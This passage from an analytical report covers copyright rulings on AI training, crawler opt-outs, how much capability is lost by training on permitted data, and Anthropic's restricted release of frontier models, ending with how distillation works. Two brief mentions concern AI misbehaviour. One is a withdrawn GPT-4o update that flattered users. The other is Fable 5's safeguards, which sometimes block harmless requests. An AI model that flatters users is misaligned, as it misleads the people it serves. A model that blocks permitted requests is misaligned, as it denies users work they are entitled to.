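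European courts have also considered whether the finished model is itself a copy. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters and that storing them was a form of copying. European law allows copying to analyse text, but the court held that memorising lyrics goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs.

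In July 2026 the same court ruled against the AI music company Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". GEMA had argued that Suno could produce songs barely distinguishable from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the music site laut.de, reports that Suno may no longer copy the six songs or train on them without permission and must disclose its profits from them. This ruling is not final, and OpenAI has appealed against the earlier one.

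The High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a model in the same month as the first Munich ruling. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for using its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that importing the model meant importing an unlawful copy. The judge disagreed because the model did not store the photographs. The judge found only limited trade mark infringement, in some early outputs that reproduced Getty's watermark. Getty later received permission to appeal on whether the model was a copy.

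Different evidence may explain much of the disagreement. The Munich court had seen the model output nearly complete lyrics, while the London court found that Stable Diffusion held no copies. If courts keep making this distinction, a developer can reduce its risk by removing duplicates from its data and blocking memorised output, while losing little training text. But Getty's withdrawal shows a weakness in national copyright law, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

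### The EU's duties and Japan's exception

The European Union allows commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if the developer has lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Opt-outs for online material must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content used for training.

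These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble says the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, so a developer that wants to sell in Europe should not be able to avoid it by training in another country.

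Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers list their main datasets and the largest web domains from which they collected text, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They do not have to list individual works, so although a newspaper can often tell that a developer collected its site, a novelist cannot tell whether a particular book was in the data. Rights holders say this makes their rights hard to enforce. Developers answer that a fuller list would reveal their methods to competitors, and that nobody could reliably name the owner of every web page.

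Japan gives owners much less control. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy a work for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the work. Owners cannot opt out simply by objecting. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The government gives the example of copying a database that its owner already sells for data analysis. Japan therefore allows developers to train on ordinary published writing but protects the market for specialised training data, the kind of data at issue in the Ross case.

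### From polite requests to locked doors

Instead of suing, a site owner can try to keep crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, from copying the site. The usual method is a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers that should stay away. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to exclude AI crawlers completely from about 5% of the text in one of these datasets, C4, and from 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted some use of 45% of C4.

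The opt-outs mainly affect new collection. A developer that crawled a site in 2022 still has those pages, while developers that start later may have to pay for them or do without. The effect on a model's ability depends on whether the closed pages contain something the open ones lack.

Blocking has since become common among news publishers. The marketing software company BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites in late 2025 and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data. But crawlers can ignore a site's robots.txt file. TollBit, a company that charges AI crawlers for access, estimated that 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated the file's instructions, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has an interest in showing that voluntary instructions fail, although its figures come from traffic it can observe directly.

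American law gives these instructions little force. In the OpenAI litigation, Kang reports, the court dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis because robots.txt directives are "merely requests" and don't control access. But a California judge let YouTube creators continue their suit against ByteDance, TikTok's owner. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, they had plausibly alleged that ByteDance got around some of YouTube's technical protections to collect millions of videos. A data owner in the United States therefore has a stronger claim if it restricts access technically, while in Europe a machine-readable request can be enough.

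Websites that can block AI crawlers can also charge them for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the site can respond with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay.

Even a very low price per page would add up to a large sum. At roughly 1,750 tokens per page, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about 19 billion pages. At one cent per page, the text would cost $190 million. If a developer had to pay for ten pages to find one worth keeping, the total would be $1.9 billion. The developer could use the collection for many models, but would have to pay before knowing which pages were useful.

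### What a book costs compared with computing power

The Anthropic settlement is the clearest price so far for ignoring ownership. To compare it with the price of computing power, recall that nanochat needed about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP and cost roughly $100 to train. At that rate, a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP would cost:

10^26 / (3.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar) ≈ $260 million

The $1.5 billion settlement would pay for almost six such runs. Large developers pay less for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which used five times as much compute, cost about $490 million. At that price per unit of compute, the settlement would pay for around fifteen of the smaller runs.

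The contrast is much greater for a single book. A 100,000-word book contains about 125,000 tokens, and training DeepSeek-V4's larger model on it once takes about 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP. The table compares the cost of that compute with three prices for the book. The $20 price for buying and scanning a used copy is an assumption. The last price is what Microsoft reportedly paid HarperCollins for a three-year licence, to be split equally between the publisher and the author.

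| Cost for one book | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute to train on it once | $0.10 |
| Buying and scanning a used copy | $20 |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 |

Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have bought and scanned all 482,000 books for about $10 million, less than 1% of what it paid. Anthropic therefore paid the $3,000 per book as a penalty for how it acquired the books, not for the right to train on them. As long as that reasoning holds, ownership of published books adds a modest cost and some delay for an American developer.

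If higher courts adopt Chhabria's view of dilution, licence prices would matter far more. The 482,000 books in the settlement contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the 33 trillion in DeepSeek's training data. Licensing all 33 trillion at the settlement's rate would cost about $790 billion, so developers would license a small selection and leave out the rest. Web pages would surely cost less than books, but a developer would still have to find and pay millions of owners.

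Developers argue that this cost of bargaining is the main problem. Any single book makes almost no difference to a model, so negotiating over it can cost more than it is worth. Meta tried to license books before turning to pirate libraries. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, it gave up because licensing proved harder than it had expected. Rights holders reply that bodies such as GEMA already license huge catalogues, and that publishers are signing deals with AI companies. They also point out that if every owner receives nothing because each contribution is small, developers pay nothing for a very valuable collection. Chhabria accepted part of this argument when he rejected Meta's suggestion that having to pay would harm the public interest.

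### Proving where data came from

After Bartz, two identical digital copies of a novel can have different legal consequences, depending on whether the developer bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate site. The text itself doesn't show how it was obtained, so a developer needs a record of the source, the collection date, the licence and any opt-out in force at the time.

Such records are often poor. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them and the wrong licence for many others. The problem grows when developers combine datasets or have a model rewrite them, because a synthetic page may show no sign that it derives from a source the developer had no right to use. Good records let a laboratory remove a disputed source before the next training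 run. Without them, it may have to rebuild its collection or accept the legal risk.

### Who gains from owning data

Licensing deals favour wealthy companies. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. These sums are small compared with a frontier laboratory's spending on computing power, but a university or a new company could not afford many such deals. Strict copyright rules could therefore help authors while also protecting the largest developers from competition. By contrast, Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, told Stein that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

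Some companies hardly need to buy data. Google owns YouTube and can set the terms on which others use it, while ByteDance is defending a lawsuit over how it collected YouTube videos. Thomson Reuters can train on its own headnotes, but a rival has to pay lawyers to write new ones. Copyright exceptions do not give developers access to the private records of hospitals and banks, which could still refuse to share them even if American courts declared all training fair use.

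Openly released datasets, such as Nvidia's, weaken this advantage for ordinary web text, but web text is a poor substitute for a lawyer's annotations or a hospital's treatment records. If experts can recreate such knowledge, as OpenAI's bankers reportedly did, a developer can pay them to do so when the data's owner refuses access. Experts can't recreate knowledge from memory when it depends on real patients or a factory's own machines, so an owner who refuses access can prevent developers from getting it.

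## How much capability is lost by training only on permitted data?

A developer training only on permitted data must decide what counts as permission. It can loosely include any public page whose site hasn't opted out, or strictly limit itself to works that are in the public domain or that their owners have openly licensed for anyone to use. In one widely used collection of web pages, respecting opt-outs removes about 8% of the text. The largest openly licensed collection is about 0.5% of the size of the estimated stock of usable text on the indexed web.

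Some text passes the strict standard but fails the loose one. Posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, carry an open licence, but the company blocks AI crawlers. A robots.txt file records what the site's operator wants, which may differ from what the people who wrote the text agreed to.

### Training with and without opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability is lost under the loose standard. The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file when it collects a page, but the owner may opt out years later. The researchers therefore checked each site's file as of January 2025 and removed all pages, however old, from sites that blocked the main AI crawlers.

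They trained one model on the full collection and another on the 92% that remained, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They call the difference in performance the data compliance gap. For a third model, they also removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

| Training data | Average score on ten tests |
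|---|---|
| Full collection | 42.5% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6% |

The second model's slight advantage comes from one test, WinoGrande, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on the full collection leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. Differences this small are probably noise.

A bigger problem is that the models were too weak for some of the tests. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing yields 20%, and the first two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. On MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, both scored 32.0%. If a model is mostly guessing, we can't learn much from its score about what is missing from its training data.

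### Losses in medicine, tables and misleading claims

Opt-outs are most common among news, science and health sites, so an average over general tests can hide losses in those subjects. Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of factual questions in several categories. The model trained without opted-out sites did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to mislead. The researchers suggest that scientific and medical pages contain many tables, and that news articles help a model resist false claims.

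In one experiment on medical data, a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens was trained on another 100 billion, with and without pages from nine blocked medical sites such as WebMD. Adding the medical pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on Pinocchio's health and science questions. Adding news or mathematics and science pages instead changed these two scores by up to 1.1 points, so the medical gains are only modestly larger than the noise.

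Even a small gain is notable, because the blocked medical sites supplied very little of the training text. They hold about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion in the permitted collection. At that ratio, the model was trained on only about 200 million tokens from them. The blocked news sites in the same experiment hold a tenth as much text as the medical sites, so the lack of a clear benefit from news is weak evidence that news has no value.

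Larger models might lose more. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that large models memorise facts more readily, and that theirs were too small for a reliable test of mathematical and scientific reasoning. They also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about articles in The New York Times. The model trained on the full collection answered 28.9% correctly and the one trained without opted-out sites 27.5%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without being shown the articles. A model that knows so much more could lose much more when its developer removes a source. But the overall gap on Pinocchio shrank with longer training, so losses may not always grow with scale.

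### Why blocked articles stay in the data

Removing a newspaper from the training data leaves many of its facts in place because other sites repeat them, sometimes word for word. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with a page from The New York Times. After the researchers removed opted-out sites, the share was still 0.267%, so most of the matching documents were on other sites. One was a blog's copy of a Times article about a quantum computing laboratory.

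Not every match is an unauthorised copy. Medical Xpress, a health news site that blocks crawlers, republishes university press releases and agency stories, which other sites also carry. Some matches with Stack Exchange were quotations, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

An opt-out therefore gives an owner control over a web address, not over the text or the facts in it. Copyright still covers an unauthorised copy on someone's blog, but the developer has to find that copy before excluding it. Fan and colleagues could find copies because they had the original articles to search for. A developer could do the same for owners who supply their text, but a robots.txt file is not a request to do so.

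Copies on other sites also weaken an owner's bargaining position. If a model performs about as well without news sites, a single newspaper can't charge much for training rights. The newspaper has more bargaining power when chatbots look up today's news, because other sites may not have copied its stories yet. Medical publishers seem better placed to charge for training, since removing their pages appeared to lower scores.

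### Apertus: respecting opt-outs at a larger scale

The largest well-documented test of the loose standard is Apertus, a pair of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied the January 2025 opt-outs to pages going back to 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. To keep the models from memorising passages, they also excluded about 2% of tokens from the loss calculation, so the models were never trained to predict every word of a passage.

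Training the larger model took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, thousands of times more than the models in the previous experiment did. The table compares both models, before post-training, with open models of similar size. The factual average covers seven tests, including MMLU and several on knowledge of particular regions or languages.

| Model | MMLU | Factual knowledge | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
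| Apertus 8B | 61.6% | 56.9% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 53.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9% | 58.6% | 64.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.3% | 72.5% | 69.8% |

The smaller Apertus is about as good as Meta's Llama of the same size, but the larger one is almost 11 points behind on MMLU. Missing pages may explain part of this gap, since a large model can retain more rare facts, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. The larger Apertus did worse than the smaller one on ARC, a set of school science questions (70.6% against 72.7%), and on questions about Switzerland (60.2% against 62.1%). Both models had trained on nearly the same text, so this suggests a problem in the larger model's training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did not have time to work out how the learning rate should change with scale.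 About 40% of the training text was in languages other than English, which probably lowered the English scores but helped the larger model get the highest score on XCOPA, a multilingual reasoning test, of any model they compared.

Apertus shows that a developer can respect opt-outs and still assemble 15 trillion training tokens, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much capability is lost by leaving out the opted-out pages. Measuring that would require training two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes the opted-out text.

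The Swiss developers released a new version of Apertus in October 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the additional training introduced images and audio, and the revised data mixture had provenance requirements. A month earlier, Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reported that Apertus had more than four million downloads but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website calls the models competitive with top open models of the same size. Both descriptions can be fair, because the best open models are now much larger. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has more than twenty times as many parameters as the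 larger Apertus model.

### Training only on openly licensed text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested the strict standard. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, code and video transcripts. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, including commercial use.

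Checking the licences took a lot of work, partly because people repost works under open licences they have no right to grant, known as licence laundering. The team rejected whole sources, such as the research index OpenAlex, when they doubted that the licence information came from the copyright holder. For ordinary web pages, they first searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They removed many of these sites because a page can display an openly licensed photograph beside an article that has no such licence. For video, they chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original, openly licensed speech.

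They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
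|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8% | 76.2% | 19.9% | 53.4% |
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 42.4% | 62.6% | 36.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 55.8% |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 49.8% | 64.4% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 48.5% | 74.1% | 43.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% | 71.3% |

Comma's lead over the two Llamas depends on two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 leads the smaller Comma run by 59.9% to 58.9%, and Llama 2 leads the larger one by 62.1% to 60.6%. The Llamas also date from 2023, before recent advances in filtering.

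In a smaller but fairer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on openly licensed text averaged 40.8%, compared with 43.7% for the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Models trained on three earlier collections meant to contain only permitted text averaged between 36.2% and 37.6%.

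Almost all of the loss was in everyday knowledge. The model trained on licensed text matched the FineWeb model on ARC and slightly beat it on MMLU, but trailed by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA, a test of practical physical reasoning. The problem is the collection's coverage rather than its size. According to the paper, it has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. Governments and scientists often publish under open terms, but someone who writes about repairing a bicycle rarely thinks to add a licence.

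The much larger gap between Comma and Qwen3 is weak evidence of the effect of licensing alone, because Qwen3 trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens. But a developer limited to openly licensed text could not have matched that amount without a lot of repetition.

### Is there enough permitted text for a frontier model?

After filtering and removing duplicates, the Common Pile shrinks from about 7,600 gigabytes to 1,838. At four bytes per token, it contains:

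1,838 billion bytes / 4 ≈ 460 billion unique tokens

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares that requirement with the text available under each standard. It applies the 8% loss from opt-outs to the estimated 100 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. The third row assumes that developers also avoid all text restricted by terms of service, which made up 45% of the C4 dataset.

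| Text the developer may use | Unique tokens | Passes needed for 18 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All usable text on the indexed web | 100 trillion | 0.2 |
| Without opted-out sites | 92 trillion | 0.2 |
| Without text restricted by terms of service | 55 trillion | 0.3 |
| The Common Pile after filtering | 0.46 trillion | 40 |

Opt-outs at the January 2025 level barely affect the supply of text. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, the stock runs out about five weeks sooner if 8% of it is lost, and about eight months sooner if 45% is lost. These percentages come from particular datasets and may not hold for the whole web, but the true share would have to be far higher to prevent a training run of this size.

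Openly licensed text falls far short. By the 2023 estimate of what repeated tokens are worth, four passes over the Common Pile would be as useful as 1.7 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of passes could be worth more than about 7.4 trillion. With four passes and 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could train a model with about 92 billion parameters:

6 × 92 billion × 1.84 trillion ≈ 10^24 FLOP

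That is somewhat more compute than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, and about one five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The larger Comma run already exceeded this amount of repetition for some sources, making up to 16 passes over them.

More openly licensed text exists than the Common Pile contains, especially in languages other than English. Common Corpus, a collection of similar size, covers more languages, but Kandpal and colleagues consider some of its licence information unreliable. Even if it shared no text with the Common Pile, adding it would only roughly double the total. The supply is also growing slowly compared with demand. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, which implies growth of roughly 15% a year. Buying licences might fill the gaps in everyday knowledge, but it could not supply trillions of tokens at book prices.

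### Text written by models that learned from unlicensed work

Synthetic text could enlarge a small permitted collection, but most capable models were trained on works whose owners never gave permission. Kandpal and colleagues left out text generated by language models because nobody has established whether a person may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. The output might repeat a protected passage, and even if it doesn't, it may contain knowledge from the works the developer wanted to avoid. A developer can record which model generated a page, but researchers still have no dependable way to trace the page to the works that influenced it.

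Apertus's developers treated web pages carefully, but some of what the model learned came from other models that may have been trained on opted-out pages. Its final pretraining stage included a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The developers also used Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training data is not public, to rate computer code and to score answers during later training. These steps did not add any opted-out pages to Apertus's own training set.

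A developer could avoid the problem by using a writer model trained on permitted data. Under the loose standard, a suitable one probably exists. Kang and colleagues found that a writer with 8 billion parameters was as useful as one with 70 billion, and the smaller Apertus scores nearly as well on MMLU as the Llama model of its size. Under the strict standard, the developer would need a weaker writer, such as Comma. The best rewriting method that Kim and colleagues tested was only as useful as having 1.8 times as much real text, but the Common Pile, even when used for four passes, would need to be more than ten times larger to supply a run of 10^26 FLOP.

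## Does withholding a model limit capability or only access?

Rules about training data take effect before a model exists, whereas deployment control takes effect afterwards, and no scaling law has a term for it. A finished model is equally capable whether a billion people use it or nobody does, so withholding it can affect only the capability of later models.

Withholding a model can limit capability as well as access, because a model can contribute to further progress in four ways. Its sales pay for computing power, its users supply feedback and new tasks, the laboratory's own researchers can use it to build its successor, and outsiders can train their models on its outputs. Withholding the model from the public cuts off most of the sales and feedback and slows rivals who would have learned from its outputs, but the laboratory can still use it internally.

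### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, on a broad range of tests, and it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. The company feared that attackers would use the same skill. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

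Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The first members were launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, beyond which they paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It later added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

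The public waited nine weeks for a comparable model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. It cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. Fable 5's safeguards pass requests on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

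Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend on the AECI, the company's index of capability tests. Opus 4.7, which went on general sale nine days after the Mythos announcement, scored only about one point above that trend, so the jump was not visible in the company's products.

The restriction did not visibly slow progress in later models. Between June and November, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by 9.5 points, a rate of about 23 points a year. The earlier trend was about 14 points a year, although Anthropic may have recalibrated the index in between. We can't observe how fast progress would have been if the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

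### How much do lost sales reduce computing power?

Anthropic's revenue kept growing while it withheld its best model. Around the time of the Mythos announcement, the company reported annualized revenue of more than $30 billion. By late May, when Fable 5 was not yet on sale, it put the figure at about $47 billion. Selling Mythos Preview might have brought in more, but the model would also have needed processors that were serving customers of Anthropic's other models.

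Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives no amounts in that passage, but the growth estimates for the industry allow a rough calculation of what lost revenue would do to capability. Take the combined 30-fold yearly gain from more compute and better efficiency, and suppose that lost sales reduce the compute for the next model by a fraction s. The laboratory then falls behind its earlier schedule by:

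delay in years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln 30

A 10% cut in compute delays a laboratory by 11 days, and a 50% cut delays it by about two and a half months. The true delays would be longer, because experiments also need compute, so a laboratory with less of it would find efficiency gains more slowly. Even so, withholding one model for a few months should have little effect on capability if the laboratory has other models to sell.

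A laboratory that sold nothing would depend entirely on investors. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), enough for about 310 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $260 million each. But investors paid that much for a company with fast-growing sales, and they would presumably pay far less for one that planned never to release its models.

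### What a laboratory learns from users

Users can improve a model by accepting or rejecting its work. In 2025, the coding company Cursor described using RL to train its Tab model, which suggests the next edit to a program, on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. A laboratory that withholds a model loses this kind of feedback.

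User feedback can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. The company concluded that it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

For the hardest skills, a few expert users may provide more useful feedback than millions of ordinary ones. The 200 or so organisations in Project Glasswing include many that can tell whether a reported software flaw is real, so Anthropic kept a valuable source of feedback while excluding the public. AI companies also promise business customers never to train on their data, which reduces what a general release would add. A restricted release probably loses more feedback on other kinds of tasks, because a security team will not show a laboratory how its model fails at tax returns or lesson plans.

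Feedback from users also helps developers improve safeguards. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to be cautious and said it was working to reduce false alarms. It can study real requests to Fable 5 to do this, but it has no comparable record for a model the public has never used.

### Anthropic's pause on releases and its unreleased models

In late November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which check users' requests and the models' answers and block dangerous material. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him explaining that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

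Several news reports treated this pause and a separate delay in training the company's next model as one event. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes the two and notes that customers could still use all existing models, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. The release pause had a condition for ending but no end date. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors evidently did not expect serious harm to sales, although the rise could have had other causes.

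Anthropic already had stronger models than the ones it was selling. The table combines the figures that 机器之心 gives from Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Public? | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | No | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 0.231 | 181.8 |
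| Fable 5.2 | November | Yes | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November internal model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public models gained 1.9 points a month between June and November, so this lead equals three to four months of progress at that rate. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower, which suggests that better post-training accounts for part of the capability of Fable 5.2, which the public received three months later.

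OpenAI has an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has no capability score for the unreleased model.

These figures show that the best model's capability can keep rising for months while public access doesn't change. They don't show that a laboratory could manage without releasing any models, because Anthropic was selling several others throughout.

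### Models that only their makers use

Withholding a model from customers does not stop a laboratory from using it for research. Kaplan notes on the chart that the internal model with the lowest loss is the strongest one Anthropic's staff are using. An earlier risk report from the company describes another model, known only as Model 2, which it intended purely for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the AECI, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal tasks, or considered it too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors.

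Such models seem to speed up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic in October judged that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

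Withholding a model from the public could even help research by freeing processors. Suppose a laboratory uses 44% of its compute to serve users, as estimated for OpenAI, and the rest for research. If withholding a model moved a quarter of the users' share to research, research compute would rise from 56% to 67% of the total, an increase of a fifth. In Tadepalli's model, where progress grows with research compute raised to the power of 0.45, research would then go 8% faster. The gain would last only as long as the laboratory could pay for the processors without those customers.

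Deployment controls could therefore limit capability most directly by restricting how a laboratory uses its own models. Anthropic limited one model's internal use while it continued testing, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects such delays to slow later models.

### How distillation works, and what it can't copy

A released model can also help its developer's competitors. In the original form of distillation, a small student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose that the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the teacher gives Monday a probability of 0.5, Tuesday 0.3 and Friday 0.2. The student's loss for that token is:

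−(0.5 × ln q_Monday + 0.3 × ln q_Tuesday + 0.2 × ln q_Friday)

Each q is the probability the student assigns to that day. Ordinary text would show only the day the writer chose, so the student learns more from each example when it trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

A competitor with only a paid account usually sees only the finished answer. It can still collect many answers and train on them as ordinary text, which is a form of synthetic data. DeepSeek tested this with its own models in its report on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

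Copying a model through distillation can be cheap. If 800,000 answers contained 5,000 tokens each, the resulting 4 billion tokens would cost about $200,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, and about $500,000 at Mythos Preview's price. A high price therefore does little to prevent distillation, but refusing to sell the model to the public is a strong defence.

A student model usually learns only what its training examples cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed little improvement on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style more readily than its knowledge. In the R1 experiment, by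 contrast, the examples covered mathematics thoroughly, included the reasoning behind each answer and were used to train a strong base model.

Distillation also can't make a student model better than its teacher without another source of improvement, such as RL on new tasks. It mainly makes existing abilities cheaper to acquire. A company that relied on distillation alone would have to wait for somebody else's next model before it could improve its own.

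### Do rivals depend on copying?

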